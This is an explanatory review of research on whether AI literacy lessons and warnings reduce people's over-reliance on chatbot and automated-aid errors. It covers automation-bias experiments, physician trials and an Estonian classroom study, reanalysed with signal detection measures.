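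The wording of a test also matters. In *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025), researchers taught school students to use a chatbot responsibly and then rewrote their own test. According to the paper, the researchers had known too little about what students already believed to write tempting wrong options for the original multiple-choice questions. The new version has ten true-or-false questions and five open ones, three of which are also used to collect misconceptions for later versions.

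True-or-false questions have their own weakness because students can guess correctly half the time. A student who guesses on all ten has about a 17 per cent chance of getting seven or more right. In a class of thirty who had learned nothing and guessed every answer, around five would score that high and appear to have understood the material. A class average is more reliable than an individual score, but a teacher who wants to know which students need more help would have to ask more questions.

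The same module also shows why a test should measure what students can do as well as what they know. When students practised, the researchers saw that they had not yet mastered writing effective prompts, the instructions people give a chatbot. This observation measures behaviour, though not reliance. Prompting skill still matters indirectly, because the French pupils' own questions to ChatGPT mostly produced vague or unhelpful replies.

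### Judging people by what they make

Coursework can also provide evidence of skill. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, each educator on a course had to build a chatbot and could then choose whether to use it with real people. Educators used 36 of the 214 chatbots (17 per cent) in this way, without being paid, for a total of 902 conversations. Seventy-five per cent of the chatbots' responses followed the instructions the educators had written.

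This has a clear advantage over a quiz because it shows what happens when strangers use the educators' work. But the educators who released their chatbots were volunteers, and may have been the keenest or most skilled on the course. The 75 per cent figure also describes how well the chatbots followed instructions, which they could do while giving false answers. It does not show whether the educators would have noticed those errors.

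### Few studies can test cause and effect

Good experiments are rare across research on AI in schools. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reported for Education Week on a Stanford University review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). The reviewers, Walker, Fesler and colleagues, had gathered 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026 and judged that only 52 offered strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 new papers in their most recent search, 201 were randomised trials or similar designs, and 32 of those remained after a language model's first screening and the researchers' own checks.

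Most of the new studies took place in universities. Only five of the studies on tools for students came from American schools, up from none in the previous review. Walker and colleagues also reviewed the effects of AI tools such as tutoring chatbots, not of lessons about AI, so the 52 papers cannot be counted as 52 tests of AI literacy programmes. The number of strong experiments on such programmes in schools may be far smaller.

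Two of the university studies in the review come close to addressing calibrated reliance. Anand and Idan had 179 undergraduates, mostly engineers, study machine learning and language models for three days with ChatGPT or with other resources. Students who were better at prompting a chatbot and at filtering and verifying its output learned more from it. This suggests that the skills AI literacy programmes hope to teach are useful, though students who already have them may have learned more because they were stronger in other ways. Islam and colleagues compared three ways of working with an AI among 42 undergraduates. Those who had to answer alone before consulting the AI rated it as less credible than did those who could use it freely, while a group that had to verify its output did not differ significantly. Because the outcome was a rating, it doesn't show whether lower trust led to better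 decisions or only to fewer accepted answers.

Evidence about lasting effects is scarcer still. Walker and colleagues describe some American studies that found learning gains three days to a week later, but conclude that nobody has yet shown whether gains from AI tools last longer. Lasting effects are even harder to measure for a course on chatbots, because the tools may change before the follow-up test. A student who still remembers in 2028 what a 2026 chatbot got wrong may be misled by that knowledge when using a newer one.

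### A test for 15-year-olds

The OECD plans a test that could record behaviour on a much larger scale. In 2029 its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares 15-year-olds across countries, will include media and AI literacy. The test will simulate online environments, including social media and generative AI tools, according to Media & Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. Piacentini and Vargas-Madriz give the OECD's reasons in *A Vision for Media and AI Literacy in the Digital Age*. These include the false and manipulated information people regularly meet online and the risks of generative AI for public debate and education. Both also worked on the first draft of the assessment's framework, *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (2026).

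A simulated chatbot would let the test's designers control which of its answers are right or wrong, then record what students do with each. They could calculate both sensitivity (d') and the criterion for very large groups of students, which no school quiz can do. The simulation would need to include plenty of right answers, because otherwise the country whose students most distrusted the chatbot would rank first.

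Even a well-designed test of this kind would compare countries rather than lessons. Students in one country might judge a chatbot's answers about climate better because they had learned more about climate. To credit an AI literacy programme with better judgement, researchers would need to know which students had taken it and compare them with similar students who had not, preferably after choosing the schools at random.

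## What happened when people were trained to resist misplaced trust before?

Few evaluations of AI literacy programmes record what students do with a chatbot's wrong answers, but psychologists have studied how people respond to automation errors since the 1990s. They gave people a machine that was usually right, made it fail at planned moments and counted how many of its mistakes they caught. Some also tried to prevent misplaced trust by warning people, ordering them to check or letting them see the machine fail. The participants were adults, and most of the machines were much simpler than a chatbot.

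### Missing an event and following a wrong instruction

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Accepting a chatbot's wrong answer is a commission error. Students would make an omission error if they asked a chatbot to find the factual mistakes in an essay, corrected the two it listed and didn't look for a third.

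Skitka, a psychologist, worked with Kathleen Mosier, who studied cockpit automation at a NASA research centre. In one experiment, 80 undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

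The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students who never had an aid missed 0.18 of them. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and almost a quarter followed all six, although checking the gauges or map would have shown the instructions were wrong.

The students underrated the aid but still followed it when it was wrong. Afterwards they estimated that it had announced about 81 per cent of events and given correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure for both was 94 per cent. Judged only by a questionnaire about the aid's accuracy, they would have seemed too sceptical of it.

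Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map tended to make more errors (r = 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors). It is less clear whether doubting the aid helped, because a lower opinion of the aid's reliability is linked to fewer errors in the report's table of correlations but to more errors in its text.

Even with these mistakes, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Teaching them to ignore the aid would have kept its errors from misleading them, but would probably have lowered their scores.

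### Warnings, orders and accountability

A second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Skitka told all of them that the aid was imperfect. One group heard that they could check its instructions, and another that they must. A third group heard that they must check, and also learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what the two kinds of error are and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with every instruction.

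| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told to check, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference. This is encouraging for AI literacy programmes because it shows that a short lesson about a human weakness can change behaviour. But students who heard it still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. The order to check, the word "Verify" and a second crew member had no detectable effect. "Verify" appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't help students decide which ones to check, and Charleston's rule about always verifying a chatbot's facts has the same problem.

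None of the remedies reduced omission errors. This may be because a wrong instruction can remind people of the lesson, but nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event. To avoid omission errors, they have to keep watching even when nothing seems to need their attention.

Skitka does not report how often each group ignored correct instructions, so sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c) cannot be calculated for the three kinds of training. In this task, though, people who checked the gauges had no reason to reject good instructions along with bad ones, so greater suspicion could lead directly to better decisions if it made people check.

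Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, who flew scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding the pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more inclined to feel accountable. Similarly, telling students that they are responsible for every fact in an essay may not make them feel responsible.

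The pilots also tended to remember seeing evidence that they had expected but that had not been there. This is a problem for any evaluation that asks students whether they checked a chatbot's answer, because some may sincerely remember a check they never made.

### Experiencing a failure or only hearing about it

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared telling people that an automated aid could fail with letting them experience its failures. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check its work by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings.

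The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, it worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they noticed. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more correctly, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

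| Failure of the aid | Students only told it could fail | Students who had also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% failed to notice the fault | 18% failed to notice |
| Second missed alarm | 22% failed to notice | 18% failed to notice |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

Students who had experienced missed alarms looked at more information while the system seemed to be working normally (19.1 clicks a minute against 14.4) and were much more likely to notice the first fault that the aid missed. The other group caught up by the second missed fault, after experiencing the first. The analysis included only 23 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference at the first missed fault is unlikely to be due to chance.

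Experiencing alarm failures did not protect students against the aid's wrong diagnosis. They had learned that the alarm could fail, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. On average, both groups looked at about 60 per cent of the information they needed to confirm a diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier, reverse experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper. The aid gave some trainees false diagnoses during practice, while others were only told it might fail. Those who had experienced false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. They did not check the system more often when the aid reported nothing wrong, so this experience, too, affected only the function that had failed.

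Checking an automated aid more does not necessarily reduce errors. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) report that between 20 and 75 per cent of participants in the group's earlier studies followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid failed after a period of working properly. Their own experiment, with 88 engineering students, offers better evidence that experience of a wrong diagnosis can reduce these errors. The researchers told all the students that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of the students, and its last was wrong for all of them. Of the 44 students who had already experienced a wrong diagnosis, two (4.5 per cent) followed the last one, compared with nine (20.4 per cent) of the 44 who had not.

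The early failure also affected how students used the aid later in the session. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had experienced the failure checked 97 per cent of the relevant information before accepting its later, correct diagnoses, compared with 92 per cent for those who had not. Stated trust fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly as the aid diagnosed later faults correctly. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasted for weeks, which a school would need to know.

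Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, and five of them had looked at all the information they needed to recognise the error. When the researchers questioned them immediately afterwards, four of the five seemed not to have taken that information in. A school that counted how many students opened a second source would record all five as successes. Asking students to write down what the source said and whether it agreed with the chatbot would be a better test, and might also make them pay attention.

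### What experience and expertise can do

Training has reduced these errors but not eliminated them. Skitka's explanation cut commission errors by about a third, and the difference between 20.4 and 4.5 per cent in the Berlin experiment is large enough to matter in a control room or a classroom. The usual summary of this research is more discouraging. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of both kinds of error and concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Their conclusion about training is right if "prevent" means eliminate.

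Expertise also protects people only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and the most experienced radiologists' share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a much higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have, so the experiment shows that experts are vulnerable but not how often AI misleads them at work.

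Medical knowledge also helped in a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. Lay people were more likely to trust the tool when it gave a persuasive explanation, whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, though still present, in people with clinical training.

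### Doctors who had taken an AI literacy course

The closest parallel to an AI literacy programme is a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes the trial. The participants were 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

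Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unchanged recommendations and 73.3 per cent with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with unchanged recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the other group. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary for doctors from NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

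These averages include the three cases in which neither group saw planted errors. If the whole unadjusted gap came from the other three, flawed advice lowered scores in those cases by about 23 points. The participants were qualified doctors working in their own field, and their 20 hours of training was longer than many school courses. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that a short course would make pupils safe from bad answers.

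But the trial can't show whether the course worked. Every participant had taken it, so, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points too, in which case the course gave no protection, or they might have lost 30, in which case it prevented about half the harm.

The gap also probably overstates how much the physicians over-relied on ChatGPT. On the three altered cases, one group received bad advice, the other received ChatGPT's original recommendations, and no group worked without advice. A physician who rejected a planted error still had to work out the diagnosis alone, while a colleague in the other group could draw on a helpful recommendation. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the loss of good advice.

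A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested whether help at the moment of decision could add to such training. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training reviewed six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a rating and traffic-light colour based on the judgement of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

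The traffic light changed with the quality of the advice, unlike the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment, so physicians could use it to see which recommendations needed more scrutiny. It also gave them a second opinion, so their higher scores do not show that they had become better judges. The benefit might disappear without the lights.

### Doubting true and false alike

Automation researchers have mostly measured whether people catch a machine's errors. Researchers who study online misinformation have also examined whether lessons make people reject true information, and some of their results are a warning for AI literacy programmes.

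In the online games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, players spread false stories so that they will recognise manipulation later. *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of these games using signal detection theory. When the true and false news items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Players became more likely to call any item false, a change in response bias (c) without a rise in sensitivity (d').

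Some interventions other than games have the same problem. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe false claims but also made true claims seem less credible.

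Other studies have found gains in judgement. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) gave people short tips for spotting false news (*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*). Among Americans, the tips reduced belief in false headlines more than belief in mainstream ones, widening the gap between the two by 26.5 per cent. More caution alone can widen such a gap, so this is weaker evidence of better judgement than a rise in d' would be. Leder and colleagues (2024) found that players of an inoculation game judged news better when they also did an exercise that told them whether their answers were right (*Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*).

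Greater scepticism is therefore a common but not inevitable side effect of these lessons. It may be more likely when a lesson contains only falsehoods, because students then learn what a false item looks like without practising on true ones.

### From control rooms to classrooms

The finding most likely to apply to schoolchildren is that a warning alone does little to reduce misplaced trust. Adults who had just heard that an aid could fail still followed it, even when a reliable instrument on the same screen contradicted it. Thirteen-year-olds probably wouldn't do much better, although none of the automation experiments tested them.

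The effects of experiencing a failure may carry over too, but a course would have to cover several kinds of failure, including omissions. If the Berlin results apply to chatbots, students who have seen one invent a book might start checking its references but still trust its arithmetic. They might also fail to notice when it leaves out an important objection to an argument, which is closer to a missed alarm than to a wrong diagnosis.

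It is less certain that pupils could make good use of their suspicion. The students in Berlin practised diagnosing faults by hand for several hours before they used the aid, and those in the 2010 experiment had to pass a test of this skill. They could then check the aid against readings that they could open with one click. A pupil who doubts a chatbot's account of photosynthesis may have nothing to check it against, or may find a textbook page but not understand it well enough to tell whether it conflicts with the chatbot's account. Suspicion could then easily lead the pupil to reject a correct answer.

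Pupils also get less feedback than the students on the simulated spacecraft, whose alarm stayed on when they ordered the wrong repair. A pupil who puts a false date in an essay may never find out, and the chatbot will seem to have been right again. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that each apparent success makes people trust an aid more and check it less, which makes the next error easier to miss. Teachers can interrupt this by telling pupils which of the answers they accepted were wrong, but only if the teachers know which ones were.

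Some misplaced trust in chatbots may come from a general tendency to defer to advice, whatever its source. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Even a lesson that corrected every false belief about chatbots might not reduce this deference. Practice in questioning a textbook or a confident classmate might also help students question chatbots.

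Finally, pupils are likely to have less attention to spare at home than in a classroom test. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. A test in which pupils do nothing but judge ten chatbot answers, one at a time, may therefore underestimate how many wrong answers they accept while finishing an essay at home.

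## Does a short explanation of how chatbots work reduce over-reliance?

The automation experiments suggest that a warning alone does little, but none tested school students with a chatbot. Puppart and Aru did so in Estonia in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). Their lesson was a text that took about four minutes to read, and they then measured what students did with ChatGPT's right and wrong answers.

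### Four minutes of reading and eight puzzles

The researchers invited 72 schools, ten of which took part, and analysed the answers of 36 final-year students aged 18 or 19. All the students first read a short online introduction to ChatGPT's strengths, such as summarising long documents and saving time on routine tasks. The text ended there for a randomly chosen control group of 17. The other 19 also read about how ChatGPT works, how to write prompts, what it gets wrong and how to use it sensibly. They read for 4.3 minutes on average, compared with 0.9 minutes for the control group.

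The longer text explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word, using the unfinished sentence "The dog is" as an example. It also showed screenshots of real errors, including one in which ChatGPT named the statesman Jaan Tõnisson as Estonia's first Olympic silver medallist. Students read that ChatGPT can fail at simple mathematics and logic, that it sounds confident even when wrong, and that its mistakes are hard to predict. The text ended with tips to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning and check facts elsewhere.

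Students then worked on eight grade 7 and 8 level puzzles from the Kangaroo mathematics contest. Puppart and Aru had tested such puzzles on GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and selected four that it solved and four that it got wrong. The errors were therefore real ChatGPT errors, but the researchers chose how often students saw them. Each puzzle appeared above a screenshot of ChatGPT's working and answer, and students had to say whether they would use that answer. Those who said no could pick from four other answers.

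Students could have spotted some of the errors without solving the puzzles. In one puzzle, ChatGPT concluded that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still used its answer. In another, it had to match four people to the ages 3, 8, 12 and 14 but gave one of them the age of 6 in an intermediate step, and 21 students used its answer.

### Warier but no more discerning

Across both groups, students used 52.1 per cent of the wrong answers (over-reliance) and refused 28.5 per cent of the right ones (under-reliance). Over-reliance was 48.7 per cent among students who read the longer text and 55.9 per cent in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lesson's only clear effect was to increase under-reliance, which was 36.8 per cent after the longer text and 19.1 per cent in the control group, a statistically significant difference (p = .025).

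Puppart and Aru analysed the two kinds of mistake separately. Combining them using signal detection formulas shows more than the separate analyses do. The counts below can be calculated from the group averages because every student judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

| | Control text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers used (H) | 55 of 68 (80.9%) | 48 of 76 (63.2%) |
| Wrong answers used (F) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) | 37 of 76 (48.7%) |
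| Sensitivity (d') | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.51 | −0.15 |
| Correct decisions about ChatGPT's answer | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The criterion moved towards zero, so students who had read the longer text were much less inclined to accept whatever ChatGPT suggested. Their sensitivity, which measures how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones, was about half that of the control group.

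The evidence is too weak to conclude that the text made their judgement worse. Assuming the 288 decisions are independent, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in d' runs from a fall of about 0.96 to a rise of 0.25. The same method gives an interval for the change in c that excludes zero, so the evidence that they became more cautious is stronger than the evidence that they became less discerning.

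Students also usually failed to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one from ChatGPT. They rejected wrong answers 69 times and then chose the correct option 22 times (32 per cent), compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options. On the hardest puzzle, about two people whose clocks are wrong, 18 students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answer and only one found the right one.

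### Problems with the experiment

With 36 students, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large benefit. Over-reliance would have had to fall by about 25 percentage points, or nearly half, to give an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. The study therefore can't rule out that the text cuts over-reliance by a quarter, which would be well worth four minutes of class time.

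Puppart and Aru's p value for over-reliance (.236) appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only for a reduction. A two-sided test on the same figures gives about .47. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted a reduction, and the result isn't significant either way. But their p value for under-reliance is two-sided, so the two p values may not be directly comparable.

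A more serious problem is that the researchers excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text. They applied no such rule to the control text, so only one group lost its most hurried readers, and students who decided quickly tended to accept ChatGPT's answers. If the five had also rushed through the puzzles and accepted every answer, under-reliance after the longer text would have been 29 per cent instead of 37, no longer significantly different from the control group's. Over-reliance would have been 59 per cent, slightly above the control group's. This is the most extreme case, and nobody knows what the five would have done, but the study's main finding depends partly on leaving them out.

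Some students counted as under-relying on ChatGPT may have had nothing against it and simply preferred to solve the puzzle themselves. When a student refused ChatGPT's answer, Puppart and Aru removed it from the list of options, so that nobody could refuse every time and then solve the puzzles alone. If ChatGPT was right, the list then contained no correct answer. One puzzle asked how many ways there are to choose two non-consecutive training days. A student who refused ChatGPT's answer of 14 to work it out alone would also arrive at 14, but find only 16, 12, 10 and 8 to choose from. The study counts this as under-reliance. The longer text, which ended with the statement that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for thinking", could well encourage students to solve the puzzles themselves.

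Two puzzles, the one about training days and one about a lion hidden in one of three rooms, also accounted for 31 of the 41 refusals of good answers. With different puzzles, the result might have been weaker or stronger.

Finally, both groups read about ChatGPT's strengths, but the control group went straight from that praise to the puzzles. The gap between the groups may therefore partly reflect extra trust in the control group, as well as extra suspicion in the other. A third group that read nothing about ChatGPT would have shown how much of the gap came from that extra trust.

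### What students may have taken from the text

One possible explanation is that the students didn't learn anything. Puppart and Aru asked them whether they felt better informed than before. Those who had read the longer text gave higher ratings for how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but not significantly higher ones for its limitations. Puppart and Aru suggest that students may have known about the limitations already. The ratings are a poor measure of learning, though. *Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele* (Puppart, 2025), an Estonian thesis on the same data, reports that 59 per cent of the control group also said they were better informed about ChatGPT's limitations and risks, even though their text described only its strengths.

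In the thesis, Puppart suggests that the text gave students a new rule of thumb, "if you don't know, don't trust". The later paper is more doubtful that general distrust explains the result, because it should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance did fall, by seven points. If sensitivity had stayed at the control group's 0.73 and only the criterion had changed, students would have used about 42 per cent of the wrong answers and refused about 30 per cent of the right ones. The actual figures were 49 and 37 per cent. Chance could easily produce seven-point gaps in groups this small, so the thesis has the better explanation.

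The content of the text also fits that explanation. Knowing that a chatbot predicts words doesn't show anyone which of its answers are wrong, and neither did the section on limitations. Students read that ChatGPT makes mistakes in mathematics and logic, but all eight puzzles were in mathematics and logic, so the warning applied equally to each. They also read that the errors are unpredictable, which is a reason to trust every answer less. Two of the three tips didn't help, because students could not ask a screenshot the same question again and the working was already there. The third was to check the answer themselves, but few managed to solve the puzzles when they tried.

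Puppart and Aru had hoped that the text would make students think more slowly, but both groups took a little over a minute and a half on average to decide about each answer. Students who took longer over the wrong answers used fewer of them (r = −0.41), which Puppart and Aru connect with research linking over-reliance to fast thinking. But students who took longer over the right answers also rejected more of those (r = 0.35), so slower students may have rejected more answers regardless of quality. Another possibility, raised in the thesis, is that more able students recognised the right answers quickly.

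### Two texts that reduced over-reliance

Puppart and Aru contrast their result with two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce over-reliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) gave university students a five-minute text meant to improve their AI literacy. Afterwards the students accepted less bad advice and rejected less good advice. If both errors fell, sensitivity must have risen, which the Estonian text failed to achieve. The study measured behaviour, but the students were probably not judging the output of a real language model, because Puppart and Aru describe the earlier experiments as using simulated AI systems.

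Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied people who made decisions with help from a machine-learning model, again not a chatbot. Such models tend to become less accurate on data unlike their training data. A short text warning people about this significantly reduced their over-reliance. The result concerns people's behaviour rather than their intentions, and it leaves open whether they also became less willing to accept the model's good advice.

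Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a simulated system differently from ChatGPT. In the thesis, Puppart reasons that a few sentences about an unfamiliar AI's weaknesses can influence people in an experiment because they are still forming an impression of how good it is, whereas students who have used ChatGPT for two years already have one. If so, a short text should become less effective as chatbots become more familiar, although nobody has tested that directly.

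### A reminder under every answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used a real language model, GPT-4o. They recruited 400 adults in the United States through an online platform and gave each of them two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two questions that asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. Participants answered alone first, then saw advice that GPT-4o had written in advance and answered again, with a small bonus for getting it right. The researchers made about half of the advice bad.

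A quarter of the participants saw a disclaimer after every piece of advice, which began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The disclaimer doesn't explain how a chatbot works or what it gets wrong, so it teaches much less than a lesson would. Bo and colleagues had some reason to think it might work, because an earlier classroom study had found that a similar disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance.

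The table shows results for cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. For the jars, participants count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. The last two columns come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published shares.

| Task | Advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Without disclaimer | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
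| Logic | With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Jars | Without disclaimer | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars | With disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |

On the logic questions, the one-sentence disclaimer seems to have made people better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, as a teacher would want, while barely changing how readily they accepted its answers overall. On the jar task, people got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and only became more cautious, as they might after a general warning.

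Puppart and Aru overstate this study's findings when they cite it as showing that disclaimers reduce both kinds of mistake. Both fell only on the logic questions, and even there the increase in good advice followed was not significant by itself (p = .2). The disclaimer did significantly improve the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed (p = .04). But Bo and colleagues compared that ratio for three interventions, on the logic questions and at three cut-offs for the jars. This was the only one of those 12 comparisons with a p-value below .05, and a single result like that could easily be luck. The final answers were also not significantly more accurate with the disclaimer than without it.

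Of the other two interventions, one highlighted words the model was unsure of, and the other left participants to work out the answer from the model's reasoning. On the logic questions, both made participants significantly better at resisting bad advice. Participants also followed less of the good advice, though that drop could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues conclude that such interventions reduce over-reliance but generally fail to produce appropriate reliance.

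They also doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time. The constant "Verify" in Skitka's experiment failed, which supports their doubt.

### Which questions to ask at all

People can also avoid a chatbot's errors by not asking it certain questions. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (2025) describes a randomised trial with about 600 Australian adults who had no university education and had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. One group watched an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw a set of images and a third was the control. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about various health scenarios. Some scenarios were riskier because the answer would normally need a clinician's interpretation.

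On a five-point scale, the average intention to ask ChatGPT in the riskier scenarios was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. Intentions in the lower-risk scenarios did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .80). People who saw the images or the animation also knew more about ChatGPT and trusted its responses less than the control group did.

This is the most selective effect of any short explanation described here. If people had lost confidence generally, they should have been put off the low-risk questions too, but they weren't. Because trust fell overall, a questionnaire about trust alone would have made the materials look like another blanket warning.

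But the trial measured intentions, not behaviour. Participants had just learned that some health questions are unsuitable for ChatGPT, so they may have been repeating the lesson when they said they wouldn't ask them. They might still ask when worried about a test result. They also didn't have to judge any answers, so the trial cannot show whether they would recognise a wrong one. A school equivalent would be teaching students which homework questions to take to a chatbot, which is useful but different from teaching them what to do with the reply.

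### Why the results differ

Chance may account for some of the disagreement, since the Estonian study was small and the evidence that the disclaimer worked comes from one comparison out of 12. Differences between the studies could also contribute.

The most plausible difference is whether the explanation helped people tell which answers or questions needed more caution. Chiang and Yin told people about a specific condition in which the model gets worse, and the health materials dealt with a specific kind of question, so people could be careful in those cases and less careful elsewhere. The Estonian students got a long list of weaknesses, from invented facts to gender stereotypes, but nothing that helped them tell the four good answers they saw from the four bad ones. A text for the same puzzles might have done better if it had taught students to check the working for steps that break the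 puzzle's rules, such as a negative weight or an age that isn't on the list.

It probably also matters whether people can check the advice. Participants who doubt the model's reasoning on a logic question can reread the passage to see whether the conclusion follows, but if they doubt its jellybean estimate, they can only look again at a photograph in which many of the beans are hidden. This would explain why a reminder to verify improved judgement on the logic questions but only increased caution on the jellybean estimates. The Estonian puzzles fall somewhere in between. Students could find the errors, but following ChatGPT's working line by line takes effort, and correct answers earned them nothing extra because everyone was entered in the prize draw.

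Bo and colleagues' participants had also answered each question before they saw the advice, whereas the Estonian students saw the puzzle and ChatGPT's answer together. Someone who has already worked on a problem can compare the advice with their own answer. In the thesis, Puppart describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on a simulated AI's wrong advice if they had to answer first or wait before seeing it, though they still accepted 26 per cent of the wrong advice. A reminder to check may work better on people who have already worked out an answer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Bo and colleagues' participants also answered first on the jars.

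An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. In *Knowing About Knowing*, Gadiraju and colleagues (2023) gave some of their 249 participants a tutorial showing the mistakes an AI adviser could make. The tutorial helped people who had overrated their own performance to rely on the AI more appropriately, but it may have harmed those who had underrated themselves. Since a class contains both kinds of student, giving everyone the same text could improve some students' judgement and worsen that of others, and the class average might hardly change.

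### Newer experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the Estonian experiment with more students. The closest thing to a replication is the second experiment by Chen and colleagues. Its machine video was about as long as the Estonian text and also explained how a language model generates its answers. The video made viewers warier of self-contradictory answers but not of consistent ones.

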